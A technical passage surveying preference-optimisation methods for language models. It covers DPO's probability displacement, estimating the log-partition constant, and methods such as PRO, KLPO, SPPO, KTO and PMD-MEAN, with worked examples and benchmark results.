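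For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score, S⁺·S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖², where S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the positions of the preferred and dispreferred responses. A high score predicts displacement. The researchers ranked preference pairs by this score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained models separately on each group. In every model, training on higher-scoring groups reduced the log-probability of preferred responses more, and training on low-scoring groups increased it. Edit distance between the two responses did not predict displacement.

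The softmax adds a second effect, known as the squeezing effect. Lowering one token's log-probability by gradient descent raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains most. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A unit step against C changes their scores by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99. The new probabilities are about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002, so B's probability roughly halves even though B appears in no training pair. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this effect for Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF, where preferred and rejected responses both became less likely while probability concentrated on outputs the model was already confident about.

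The loss does little to prevent any of this. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can satisfy the objective by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the preferred response's probability. Once the margin m is large, the weight σ(−m) is near zero, so almost nothing pushes the preferred probability back up.

### Remedies

Changing the data worked best in the refusal experiment. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and DPO then raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made the rate fall again. Most of the pairs they removed had two refusals or two non-refusals. Filtering takes one pass of the model over the dataset.

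A common alternative is to add a supervised term, −log π_θ(y⁺|x), to the loss, which penalises a fall in the preferred response's probability. This term prevented the refusal rate from dropping but raised it less than filtering did. It also changes the optimum, because it rewards imitating preferred responses whether or not π* would make them more likely.

Guo and colleagues show that DPO's expected loss has the same gradient as the sum of a term that uses the preference labels and a regulariser that pulls all log-ratios towards each other. The regulariser needs no labels, so it can cover responses outside the dataset. Their method, PRO, groups all the unseen responses for a prompt into a single "hyper response" and adds it to each comparison as a third item. The hyper response's probability is one minus the total for the labelled responses, so PRO needs no extra sampling.

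For long texts, the labelled responses have tiny probabilities, so the hyper response has a probability near 1 under both models. Its log-ratio is therefore near 0, which provides the missing reference level. At the optimum, when one exists, a response's probability relative to the unseen ones rises if it wins more often than it loses and falls if it loses more often. But PRO's loss doesn't change when probability moves between two unseen responses. Guo and colleagues accept this and argue that most unseen responses start out too unlikely to matter.

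Mistral-7B was trained with PRO and with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored responses, using the best β for each method. PRO scored higher on IFEval, which tests instruction-following (29.0 against 19.2), and slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2 (20.2% against 18.4% after correcting for length). DPO scored slightly higher on the ARC science questions.

Pipano and colleagues replace the KL penalty with β Σ_y π_ref f(π_θ/π_ref). The optimum then satisfies β f′(π/π_ref) = r − λ(x), as long as every response keeps positive probability. The multiplier λ(x) takes the place of β log Z and cancels from reward differences in the same way. They show that avoiding displacement requires the minimum of f to be at a ratio of 1 or more, whereas the KL penalty has it at 1/e. SquaredPO, their method, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2. With it, only 4.21% of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first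 epoch also fell in every later one, and the win rate stayed near 51% for all four epochs.

This stability has a drawback that the win rates don't show. The loss depends on f′(t) = (log t)/t, which peaks at t = e, so it gives no incentive to make a response more than about 2.7 times as likely as before. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, π* makes C 25.9 times as likely. SquaredPO therefore suits modest adjustments better than large ones. DPO did slightly better than SquaredPO after one epoch, though not significantly. Pipano and colleagues also acknowledge that their condition is necessary but not proved sufficient.

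### When the differences determine the policy

Defenders of comparison losses can reply that the freedom comes from missing data, not from the cancellation. If β[h_θ(x,y) − h_θ(x,y′)] = r(x,y) − r(x,y′) for every pair of responses, then βh_θ(x,y) = r(x,y) + c for a constant c that does not depend on y. Normalisation forces c = −β log Z(x), as in the derivation of the tilted distribution, so π_θ = π*. Gao and colleagues use this argument for REBEL. Zhang proves similarly that, for regression on single responses, the loss is zero only at π* if the training distribution covers every response and the model can represent π*.

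Training doesn't have to compare every pair, as long as a chain of comparisons links all the responses. In the example, comparing A with B and B with C fixes both differences at 2 when β = 0.5, and normalisation then determines the probabilities. Comparing only B with C doesn't determine their total probability, which is why the policy with 99.2% on A could match the loss of π*.

No dataset contains comparisons that link all the possible responses to a prompt, and a typical dataset has two responses per prompt. How training affects the other responses depends on how the network generalises. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that a response that never appears in the data receives no preference signal.

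Drawing new pairs from the current policy during training, as REBEL does, addresses this more directly than a larger fixed dataset. If probability moves to a bad response, that response starts to appear in the samples, and the next comparisons lower its probability. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues generated the pairs from the model only once, before training, so the harmful answers that became more common never entered a comparison. The correction brings back the sampling that policy gradients require, and it works only for responses that the current policy produces often enough to be compared. At β = 0.2 in the example, π* gives C a probability of 94%, but only 2% of pairs drawn from the reference policy contain it.

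## Training on single responses with an estimated or learned constant

Comparison losses need at least two responses to the same prompt. With a value for log Z(x), one is enough, because taking logs in the definition of π* gives every response its own target:

h_θ(x,y) = r(x,y)/β − log Z(x).

As before, h_θ is the log-ratio of the model being trained. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over the training responses. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, log Z is 0.747, so the targets for A, B and C are −0.747, 1.253 and 3.253.

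Knowing the constant also removes some of the freedom that comparison losses leave. Suppose again that the data contain only B and C. Their targets fix their probabilities at 31.5% and 25.9%, so A must get the remaining 42.6%. Zhang points out that if the data omit two or more responses, the constant determines only their total probability.

### What a wrong constant does

If the estimate of log Z is too high by ε, every target for that prompt falls by ε, and the corresponding probabilities sum to e^{−ε} instead of 1. If the estimate is too low, the sum exceeds 1 and no policy can meet all the targets.

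When the training responses come from the reference policy and include every possible response, a Lagrange multiplier calculation shows that the best policy's log-ratio misses each target by an amount proportional to π_θ/π_ref. The largest misses are therefore on the responses whose probability tilting raises by the largest factor. The table shows the result for the example at β = 0.5.

| Error in log Z | A | B | C |
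|---|---|---|---|
| −0.747 (constant left out) | 68.8% | 25.0% | 6.2% |
| −0.5 | 62.1% | 29.1% | 8.8% |
| 0 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| +0.5 | 26.0% | 20.1% | 53.9% |

An estimate that is too low weakens the tilt, and one that is too high strengthens it.

Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible texts, so the model can usually meet the shifted targets by moving probability to or from unseen responses. An estimate of log Z that is 0.5 too low then makes every response in the data, good or bad, about 1.65 times as likely as it should be. The error can also reverse the direction of training, because the estimate now sets the break-even reward. At β = 0.2, π* makes B less likely than under the reference model. But most batches of 16 reference samples don't contain C, and a typical estimate from such a batch (Ẑ ≈ 14.4) gives a target that makes B about ten times as likely as under the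 reference model.

### Old responses and fresh ones

For one prompt, the gradient of the regression loss is proportional to the average of (βh_θ − r + ĉ) ∇log π_θ(y|x), where ĉ is the estimate of β log Z. An error of δ in ĉ therefore adds δ times the average of ∇log π_θ(y|x). That average is zero if the responses come from the current policy, for the same reason that a baseline does not bias a policy gradient. If the responses come from an older policy or a fixed dataset, the average is generally not zero, and the error changes the policy that training produces.

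Zhang shows that the regression gradient equals the policy gradient on the same data with the importance ratio removed. Someone training on old responses can therefore keep the ratio and ignore Z, or drop the ratio and supply Z. Dropping the ratio can greatly reduce noise, because the regression uses the log-ratio directly. The 1,000-token response whose importance weight was about 147 has a log-ratio of about 5.

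The common practice of dividing each response's loss by its length T removes the protection that fresh samples give. The error term becomes δ times the gradient of the average of 1/T, so an estimate that is too high pushes the policy towards longer responses, and one that is too low pushes it towards shorter ones.

The distinction between old and fresh data helps to explain A*-PO (Brantley and colleagues). It runs the regression on one fresh response per prompt from the current policy, using a constant estimated before training with β = 0.5. Training itself uses β = 0.001. With a pass rate of 10%, β log Z is 0.247 at β = 0.5 and 0.998 at β = 0.001. Dividing the difference by 0.001 gives a shift of about 750 nats in every target, which would ruin a regression on a fixed dataset. With fresh responses, each used for a single update, the shift only changes the baseline. The offline estimate still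 affects the noise in the gradient, but the expected update is correct even if the estimate is inaccurate.

### Estimating a pass rate during training

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, start from a target with a simpler constant. A verifier v(x,y) returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and the target discards the incorrect responses:

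π_v(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) v(x,y) / p.

Conditioning the reference model on correctness preserves the relative probabilities of correct responses, and the normalising constant is the pass rate p. For 0/1 rewards, the tilted distribution converges to this conditional distribution as β goes to zero. The total variation distance between the two is e^{−1/β}(1 − p) / [p + e^{−1/β}(1 − p)]. With a pass rate of 10%, the distance is 0.55 at β = 0.5 but only 0.0004 at β = 0.1, so the conditional distribution approximates the tilted one well even at moderately small β.

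Their method, α-DPG, does not regress log-ratios. It uses a policy gradient in which the reward of a response is

(π_v(y|x)/π_θ(y|x))^{1−α} − 1.

When α is near 0, training approximately minimises KL(π_v‖π_θ), which favours covering all the correct answers. Values near 1 give updates close to ordinary reinforcement learning, which tends to concentrate on some of them. Computing this reward requires p, which Kruszewski and colleagues estimate by averaging the importance weights π_ref v/π_θ over the responses already drawn for training, four per problem. They never let the estimate fall below 0.0001.

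In an ablation, replacing this estimate with one computed in advance from 128 reference responses per problem gave no clear advantage. This suggests that a separate sampling stage may be unnecessary in α-DPG, but the result does not carry over to log-ratio regression. In α-DPG the constant multiplies the reward. After subtracting the average reward of the other responses to the same problem, which removes the −1, an error in p only changes that problem's weight. Doubling the estimate lowers the weight by 0.07% at α = 0.999 and by 41% at α = 0.25. In a log-ratio regression, the same error would lower every target for that problem by 0.69.

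Estimating the constant from a small batch also limits the ratio π_v/π_θ. If the same four responses supply the estimate and receive the update, the ratio cannot exceed 4 for any of them, because the average includes a quarter of each response's own weight. With a precomputed pass rate of 1%, the ratio could start at 100. Kruszewski and colleagues report that training is unstable at small α unless they clip the reward at 10, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 4 unless the extreme ratios arise in some other way.

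They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The table shows the percentage of 200 test problems solved in one attempt and within 256 attempts.

| Method | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
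| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

The choice of α sets the trade-off between reliability and variety. The 2-point lead over the starting model at 256 attempts amounts to four problems, and all the evidence comes from one model and one kind of task.

### Estimators that omit the sampling probability

When responses come from a proposal q, each term in an estimate of Z must be π_ref exp(r/β)/q. Two recent methods keep π_ref in the numerator but do not divide by q.

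Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, train on stored responses with weights exp(r/β)/Z(x). This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in which better responses count for more. To estimate Z without extra sampling, they reuse the responses to all B prompts in a batch:

Ẑ(x_i) = (1/B) Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x_i) exp(r(x_i,y_j)/β).

They justify this by assuming that, in a large batch, the responses are spread uniformly over all possible texts. If that were true, q would be the same for every response, and omitting it would only rescale the learning rate. But a response to one prompt is usually a very improbable response to another, so when every prompt in the batch is different, the j = i term makes up nearly all of the sum, and Ẑ(x_i) ≈ π_ref(y_i|x_i) exp(r_i/β)/B. Dividing exp(r_i/β) by this gives a weight of about B/π_ref(y_i|x_i).

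The reward has cancelled, leaving weights that are largest for the responses least likely under the reference policy. If two responses have log-probabilities of −70 and −80, the second gets about 22,000 times the weight of the first.

Dividing by the correct density would not fix the estimate. If q is the average of the reference policy's distributions for the B prompts, the j = i term gives Ẑ(x_i) ≈ exp(r_i/β). Every weight is then about 1, and the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the stored responses. Other prompts' responses contain almost no information about Z(x_i), however they are combined. The rewards would affect training only if a batch contained several responses to the same prompt.

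Du and colleagues report that their method improves helpfulness and harmlessness by an average of 7.16% over DPO and converges more than five times as fast as GRPO. Those results concern the whole training procedure, so they are not evidence that its weights approximate π*/π_ref. Anyone reusing the method should check how the code computes Ẑ.

*Reward Partitioning Optimization* is the method of Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*. It does use the log-ratio regression, and it estimates Z only from logged responses to the same prompt:

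Ẑ(x) = Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) exp(r_j/β).

If the logged responses are distinct, Ẑ is their contribution to Z. It would be close to Z if they covered most of the tilted distribution's probability, but a handful of long texts covers almost none of it. Substituting Ẑ into the regression gives targets for π_θ that sum to 1 over the logged responses, leaving no probability for any other response.

With only one logged response, log Ẑ = log π_ref(y|x) + r/β, so the target log-ratio is −log π_ref(y|x) and the target probability is 1. The reward cancels, so a response with a thumbs-down gets the same target as one with a thumbs-up. An estimator that assumed the response came from the reference policy would instead give log Ẑ = r/β and a target log-ratio of 0, so a model that starts at the reference policy would learn nothing.

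With several logged responses, the rewards do matter, but weakly. Take two responses with log-probabilities of −100 and −120 and rewards of −1 and 1, and let β = 1. Then log Ẑ is about −101, and the target log-ratios are 100 and 102. The difference of 2 is correct, but both targets are far too high, because meeting them would make even the worse response e^100 times as likely. Early in training, the update raises the log-probabilities of both responses with nearly equal weight, much like fine-tuning on all the data.

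Faye and colleagues report that the method outperforms two other single-response methods on Flan-T5 models of 77 million to 2.85 billion parameters. Imitating the logged responses could produce this result if they are generally better than the model's own. The result therefore does not show that the method separates good responses from bad ones, and the single-response case suggests that it often cannot.

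### Learning the constant with a network

A logged prompt often has only one response, but similar prompts may have similar values of log Z. A second network can exploit this by predicting the constant from the prompt. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which Richemond and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the policy and a value network V_φ together on the loss

½ (r(x,y) − V_φ(x) − βh_θ(x,y))².

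If the loss reaches zero for every possible response, then V_φ = β log Z and π_θ = π*, because π_θ is normalised. Until then, the best V_φ for the current policy is the average of r − βh_θ, which usually differs from β log Z.

Trajectory balance is a loss from work on generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a given score. A text can be generated in only one order, so for language models the loss reduces to (log Z_φ(x) + h_θ(x,y) − r(x,y)/β)², which is DRO's loss up to a constant factor. FlowRL (2025) applies it with a learned Z_φ to reasoning models, and divides the log-probabilities by the response length T to keep gradients from exploding on long outputs. Zhang observes that averaging the log-ratio inside the squared difference changes the target. If h_θ/T must equal a given reward term minus a constant, then h_θ grows in proportion to T,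 and long responses get a stronger tilt than short ones with the same reward.

A learned constant works only if the network V_φ generalises. With one response per prompt, a sufficiently flexible network can memorise the rewards. Setting V_φ(x) = r makes the loss zero at the reference policy, so the loss can be minimised without changing the policy. A network that is too simple gives the same value to easy and hard prompts, and its error shifts the training targets for all responses to a prompt up or down together.

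Faye and colleagues criticise DRO on related grounds. They argue that errors in the value network bias the policy, especially when the logged responses differ from what the policy would write, and that training the policy and value networks together is unstable. They use these objections to motivate a competing method, but its estimate of the constant is much worse in the single-response case.

The two networks do not have to be trained together. Zhang describes a separate predictor for each kind of reward:

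- For 0/1 rewards, train a classifier to predict the pass rate, then put its prediction into the exact formula for Z.
- For rewards with a known maximum r_max, train a network to predict the average of exp((r − r_max)/β) by squared error, then take β times the logarithm and add r_max. Predicting r directly would give the mean reward.

The predictions must describe the policy that supplies the reference probabilities. They must also come from a network that has not trained on the response being scored, because a memorised reward can remove the learning signal, as in DRO.

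Classification errors matter most when β is small. If the classifier predicts a pass rate of 20% and the truth is 10%, the estimate of log Z is too high by 0.33 at β = 0.5 and by log 2 ≈ 0.69 as β approaches zero. At small β, the shift in the targets depends on the relative error in the pass rate, so predicting 2% when the true rate is 1% is just as harmful. Standard classifier training does little to prevent such errors on hard prompts.

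### Solving for the constant inside the loss

A third option is to choose the constant that best fits the current policy. Let μ be the distribution that generated the responses, and suppose for now that it is also the reference policy in the log-ratio. For one prompt, the loss with an unknown constant c is

E_μ[(βh_θ − r + c)²].

This is a quadratic in c. Setting its derivative to zero gives

c = E_μ[r] − βE_μ[h_θ] = E_μ[r] + β KL(μ‖π_θ),

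because the average of log(π_θ/μ) under μ is minus the KL divergence. Substituting this c leaves

Var_μ(r − βh_θ).

The loss no longer contains an unknown constant. Statisticians call removing the constant in this way profiling. The loss is zero only when r − βh_θ is the same for every response, which together with normalisation implies π_θ = π*.

In the three-response example at β = 0.5, training starts at the reference policy, where c is the mean reward, 0.11, and the variance is 0.118. At π*, the KL term has raised c to β log Z = 0.374, and the variance is zero. The profiled constant c therefore reaches β log Z only at the end of training and is not an estimate of it before then.

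With G responses to the same prompt, one can replace c with the group's average of r − βh_θ, recomputed at every update. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) does this, so it needs no network for log Z. Separate workers add responses to a shared store while the trainer learns from them. The responses may come from many older policies, because r − βh_θ has the same value for every response at π*, whatever distribution the response came from. The group average does not require μ to be the reference policy, unlike the formula with the KL term.

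Profiling with groups is a comparison method, however, because the variance within a group is proportional to the sum of squared differences, as in REBEL, over all pairs. It therefore leaves the same freedom as other comparison methods when responses are missing. With only one response, the group average equals that response's value, so the loss is zero for every policy.

### One rollout per prompt

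Zhang's KLPO (KL-Regularized Policy Optimization), from September 2026, needs no group because it profiles one token at a time. It is mainly used to train agents, where an episode can take minutes and may come from an older copy of the model. KLPO uses that older copy, the sampler μ, as the reference policy.

Let s be the text so far and a the next token. The sampler's advantage A(s,a) is the expected final reward after writing a, minus the expected final reward before writing it, when the sampler writes everything else. KLPO's target for each token is

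π⁺(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/β).

Advantages average to zero under the sampler, so the mean-reward part of the profiled constant disappears. The remaining term, β KL(μ(·|s)‖π_θ(·|s)), depends only on two next-token distributions, so computing it doesn't require a second response.

The advantage itself would normally require a critic. Zhang replaces it with the final reward R of the whole response, using the update direction

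Σ_t (R − βℓ_t) [∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) − Σ_v μ(v|s_t) ∇log π_θ(v|s_t)],

where ℓ_t is the log-ratio of π_θ to μ for the token at position t, and v runs over the vocabulary. The bracket averages to zero under the sampler. R differs from the advantage by the expected reward of the prefix, which is the same for every next token, and by random variation in the rest of the response, which averages to zero. Neither changes the expected update. The term −βℓ_t weakens the update as the policy approaches its target.

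The sum over v uses the sampler's full next-token distribution at every position. For a 1,000-token response and the vocabulary of 50,096 used earlier, this means storing about 50 million probabilities. Zhang proves that one extra token per position, drawn independently from the sampler, keeps the expected gradient correct. The extra tokens need no continuations or rewards. The response's own token cannot serve as the extra draw, because the bracket would then be zero. Storing only the most likely tokens and merging the others uses fewer resources in some settings, but it makes the update approximate, and the update can then change when a constant is added to every reward.

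KLPO and the response-level regression have different target distributions. Suppose again that B and C share a first token, and that the sampler is the reference policy. At β = 0.5, KLPO's target gives A, B and C probabilities of 49.9%, 27.5% and 22.6%, compared with 42.6%, 31.5% and 25.9% under π*. B and C are less likely under KLPO's target because KLPO tilts their shared token by its mean reward instead of its higher soft value. In this example, KLPO's target scores 0.368 on the original objective, slightly below the optimum of 0.374.

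The response-level target can also be wrong for agents that use unpredictable tools, because β log Z may exceed what any policy can achieve. If an agent can take only one action, after which a tool returns a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, every policy earns 0.5 on average. But β log Z is 0.717 at β = 0.5, because tilting whole trajectories makes a reward of 1 more likely, which no policy can do. KLPO avoids this error by tilting only the agent's own tokens.

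Each update is anchored at the sampler, so the reference moves from round to round, as in REBEL. β therefore controls the size of each step, not the total distance from the original model. A batch that mixes responses from several checkpoints also mixes several targets, and the trained policy ends up as a compromise between them that depends on how old the data are.

Zhang's results give the expected gradient when responses are complete and sampler probabilities are recorded correctly. They do not bound the gradient's noise, and a single final reward multiplies the update for every token in a long episode. Zhang leaves large-scale empirical evaluation and convergence analysis as next steps, so it remains open whether training with one rollout per prompt works as well as training with a group for the same total compute.

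## Replacing the constant with a simpler term, or changing the reward so that it is known

Regression on single responses requires a value of β log Z for every prompt. Some methods avoid estimating or learning this value by substituting a simpler term and accepting the error. Others transform the reward so that its distribution under the reference policy, and therefore Z, is known in advance. Both approaches change the target policy, sometimes by a lot.

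### A constant of one half

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces β log Z with a fixed number. Its method, SPPO, trains in rounds, each with the current policy π_t as its reference. The reward of a response is its win rate, the probability that a preference model prefers it to a fresh response from π_t. The exact target for βh_θ is the win rate minus β log Z, but SPPO uses the win rate minus 1/2, so a response that wins half its comparisons keeps its probability.

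Wu and colleagues justify the constant by assuming that one response in each pair always beats the other, and that either is equally likely to be the winner. As the number of sampled opponents grows, every response's win rate then approaches 1/2, and so does β log Z. The argument is weak because in this case all responses are equally good and there is nothing to learn.

A better argument for replacing β log Z with 1/2 is that β log Z approaches the mean reward as β grows, and the mean reward here is the policy's average win rate against itself, which is always 1/2. For rewards between 0 and 1, β log Z exceeds the mean by at most 1/(8β), which is 0.0125 at β = 10. At β = 0.1 the bound is 1.25, which is larger than the whole reward range, so it doesn't show that 1/2 is accurate. Wu and colleagues prove that the average policy over T rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other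 policy beats more than half the time. Their theorem assumes the exact log Z, but it also sets β proportional to √T, so the approximation improves as T grows.

Wu and colleagues also defend the constant as a policy-gradient baseline. Sampling responses from the current policy protects against a wrong constant, but SPPO samples its responses at the start of each round, so this protection weakens as the policy moves away from π_t.

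With one labelled pair per prompt, the SPPO loss is

(βh_θ(x,y⁺) − 1/2)² + (βh_θ(x,y⁻) + 1/2)².

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the winner's and loser's log-ratios, so both can fall together. SPPO sets a separate target for each log-ratio, which at β = 0.1 is +5 nats for the winner and −5 for the loser. No policy could meet these targets for all responses at once. If winners made up half of the policy's responses, their total probability would have to rise 148-fold, but it can at most double. The model can approach the targets only because the data contain so few of the possible responses.

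SPPO used 60,000 prompts and a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters to bring Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 to a length-controlled win rate of 28.53% against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. This result reflects the whole procedure, so it is little evidence for the value 1/2 in particular.

### KTO's reference point

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from single responses with a label of good or bad. It draws on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In the simplified form that Wu and colleagues give, the loss is σ(c − βh_θ) for a good response and σ(βh_θ − c) for a bad one, where the reference point is

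c = β KL(π_θ‖π_ref).

The reference point c and β log Z both act as thresholds, but they are different quantities. β log Z depends on the reward and stays fixed during training if the reference policy is fixed. The reference point depends only on the trained policy and the reference policy. It starts at zero when training starts from the reference policy, and it increases as the trained policy moves away.

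By the definition of KL divergence, c is the trained policy's average of βh_θ. At π*, where βh = r − β log Z, subtracting c leaves r − E_{π*}[r]. KTO therefore separates gains from losses at the tilted policy's mean reward. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, this mean is 0.832, while the break-even reward β log Z is 0.374. A response with reward 0.6 would gain probability under tilting but lie below KTO's reference point.

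KTO also has no finite target for βh_θ, because the loss on a good response keeps falling as its log-ratio rises above c. It therefore doesn't need Z, but it doesn't train the policy towards π* either. Matrenok and colleagues left KTO out of their experiments partly for this reason.

### Mean reward in place of β log Z

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, study a method that replaces β log Z with the mean reward of the policy that generated the responses. They call it PMD-MEAN and report that the developers of the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 used it in training. PMD stands for policy mirror descent, which repeats the KL-regularised improvement step with the latest policy as the new reference. They call the version that estimates Z from the same responses PMD-PART.

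Zhang derives an identity showing that, for a policy π_t, β log Z exceeds the mean reward by β KL(π_t‖π*). PMD-MEAN drops this KL term, which is negligible when β is large but can be most of β log Z at the values of β people use.

With 0/1 rewards, a pass rate of p = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the value of β log Z is about 0.885, while the mean reward is 0.1. The exact target for a correct answer is (1 − 0.885)/0.05 ≈ 2.3 nats, a tenfold increase in probability. PMD-MEAN's target is (1 − 0.1)/0.05 = 18 nats, an increase of about 66 million times. Correct answers already have 10% of the probability, so no policy can raise their total probability more than tenfold.

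### How normalisation corrects the target

A trained policy still has to be a probability distribution, so it can't meet the 18-nat target for every correct answer. Xu and colleagues work out which policy comes closest. Let Δ be the reward minus its mean, and let h be the log-ratio of the new policy to π_t. PMD-MEAN minimises the average of ½(h − Δ/β)² under π_t, and the new probabilities sum to one only if the average of e^h is 1. Adding a Lagrange multiplier κ for this constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

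h + κe^h = Δ/β.

The solution uses the Lambert W function, where W(z) is the number w that satisfies we^w = z:

h = Δ/β − W(κe^{Δ/β}).

Tilting subtracts the same log Z from every response's r/β. The Lambert term instead grows with the reward, so it reduces the targets of the best responses most. In the example κ is about 1.76, and the log-ratios are:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | New pass rate |
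|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | +2.30 | −17.70 | 99.999998% |
| PMD-MEAN, raw target | +18 | −2 | Impossible |
| PMD-MEAN, best policy | +2.20 | −2.20 | 90.0% |

Normalisation removes almost 16 nats from the target for correct answers and only 0.2 nats from the target for wrong ones. The resulting policy is less extreme than the exact tilt, even though its raw target for correct answers is far too high. The same happens with graded rewards. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, PMD-MEAN's best policy gives C a probability of 8.4%, compared with 25.9% under π*.

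### An extra penalty

Xu and colleagues prove that this policy is also the exact solution of a different problem, which is to maximise

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_t) − γ χ²(π‖π_t), with γ = βκ/2.

Setting the derivative of this expression to zero gives the equation above, because the KL term contributes h and the χ² term contributes a multiple of e^h. Replacing β log Z with the mean reward is therefore equivalent to adding a χ² penalty whose strength the user doesn't choose. In the example, γ is about 0.044. At the solution, the χ² penalty is 0.31 and the KL penalty is 0.09, so most of the regularisation comes from a term that is not in the stated objective.

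Reducing β does not remove this penalty. For 0/1 rewards with pass rate p, γ approaches p(1 − p)/2 as β goes to zero. Moving all the probability to correct answers gives a χ² divergence of (1 − p)/p, so the extra penalty for doing so approaches (1 − p)²/2. This limit is 0.405 at a pass rate of 10% and 0.005 at 90%, so PMD-MEAN restrains the policy most on hard prompts.

With a pass rate of 1% and β = 0.05, one ideal round of PMD-MEAN raises the pass rate to about 38%, while the exact tilt raises it to nearly 100%. A second round would take PMD-MEAN above 99.9%. Substituting the mean reward mainly delays convergence in this idealised setting.

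This analysis assumes that training covers every possible response. When training uses only a few long responses per prompt, the model can raise a correct answer's log-probability by far more than 2.2 nats by taking probability from responses outside the batch. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the targets computed from samples are systematically too high for correct answers. They show that the normalisation constraint corrects this as the number of samples grows, if the model can represent the ideal policy.

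### Why the better approximation can be less stable

Xu and colleagues draw 16 responses per prompt. For each response, PMD-MEAN subtracts the average reward of the other 15, and PMD-PART subtracts β times the log of their average weight. The table shows the resulting targets in nats for 0/1 rewards and β = 0.05.

| Correct answers among 16 | PMD-PART, correct | PMD-PART, wrong | PMD-MEAN, correct | PMD-MEAN, wrong |
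|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20.0 | −17.3 | +20.0 | −1.3 |
| 2 | +2.7 | −18.0 | +18.7 | −2.7 |
| 4 | +1.6 | −18.7 | +16.0 | −5.3 |

At a pass rate of 10%, the most likely outcome is exactly one correct answer, which happens in 33% of groups. PMD-PART then gives that answer a target of 20 nats, because the other 15 responses contain no evidence that a reward of 1 is possible. With two correct answers, the target falls to 2.7 nats. PMD-MEAN's targets change gradually and don't require large reductions in the probability of wrong answers.

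Xu and colleagues likewise find in theory that PMD-PART needs on the order of 1/p responses or more before its error becomes small. With fewer responses, PMD-MEAN has the smaller error. They suggest adapting β to each prompt's pass rate but leave this for future work.

In training on mathematics problems, PMD-MEAN was stable, while PMD-PART was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger β. Xu and colleagues show this in training curves but don't report final benchmark scores for PMD-PART. Estimation error may not be the only cause of the instability. Even with the exact Z, the target for wrong answers in the example would be −17.7 nats, so PMD-PART's targets also require a larger policy change than PMD-MEAN's at the same β.

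### Results on competition mathematics

Xu and colleagues train Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In each round, they generate 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and split them across 16 updates, so the last update uses responses from a policy that is 15 updates old. They call this a staleness of 16. The on-policy baseline generates new responses for every update.

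The scores are percentages on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, averaged over 32 answers per problem. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that computes and clips one length-adjusted importance ratio per response instead of one per token.

| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 17.08 | 10.52 | 13.80 |
| | GSPO | 15.52 | 11.98 | 13.75 |
| | On-policy gradient | 18.65 | 18.33 | 18.49 |
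| | PMD-MEAN, β = 0.005 | 19.69 | 19.48 | 19.58 |
| | PMD-MEAN, β = 0.01 | 17.60 | 17.50 | 17.55 |
| | PMD-MEAN, β = 0.02 | 22.50 | 16.67 | 19.58 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | 36.56 | 27.92 | 32.24 |
| | GSPO | 53.33 | 34.58 | 43.96 |
| | PMD-MEAN, β = 0.01 | 50.00 | 35.10 | 42.55 |
| | PMD-MEAN, β = 0.1 | 50.83 | 37.19 | 44.01 |

The rewards here are −1 and 1, so a given β has the same effect as β/2 with rewards of 0 and 1. The best setting on the larger model, β = 0.1, therefore matches the β = 0.05 used in the worked example.

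PMD-MEAN beats GRPO by nearly 6 points on the smaller model and nearly 12 on the larger one. Much of the smaller model's gain seems to come from tolerating old responses, because an ordinary policy gradient trained on-policy, without stale data, came within about a point of PMD-MEAN's best score and beat one of its three settings. PMD-MEAN's practical advantage over that baseline is speed, since generating in large batches made it about 4.5 times as fast per token.

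On the larger model, PMD-MEAN and GSPO are practically tied at 44.01 and 43.96. GSPO handles old data differently, so PMD-MEAN's large lead over GRPO on that model does not show that the implicit χ² penalty is the only effective remedy.

### A reward with a known distribution

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), the method of Matrenok and colleagues, keeps the log-ratio regression and the exact constant but changes the reward. It replaces r(x,y) with the response's quantile under the reference policy,

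u(x,y) = P_{y′∼π_ref}( r(x,y′) ≤ r(x,y) ).

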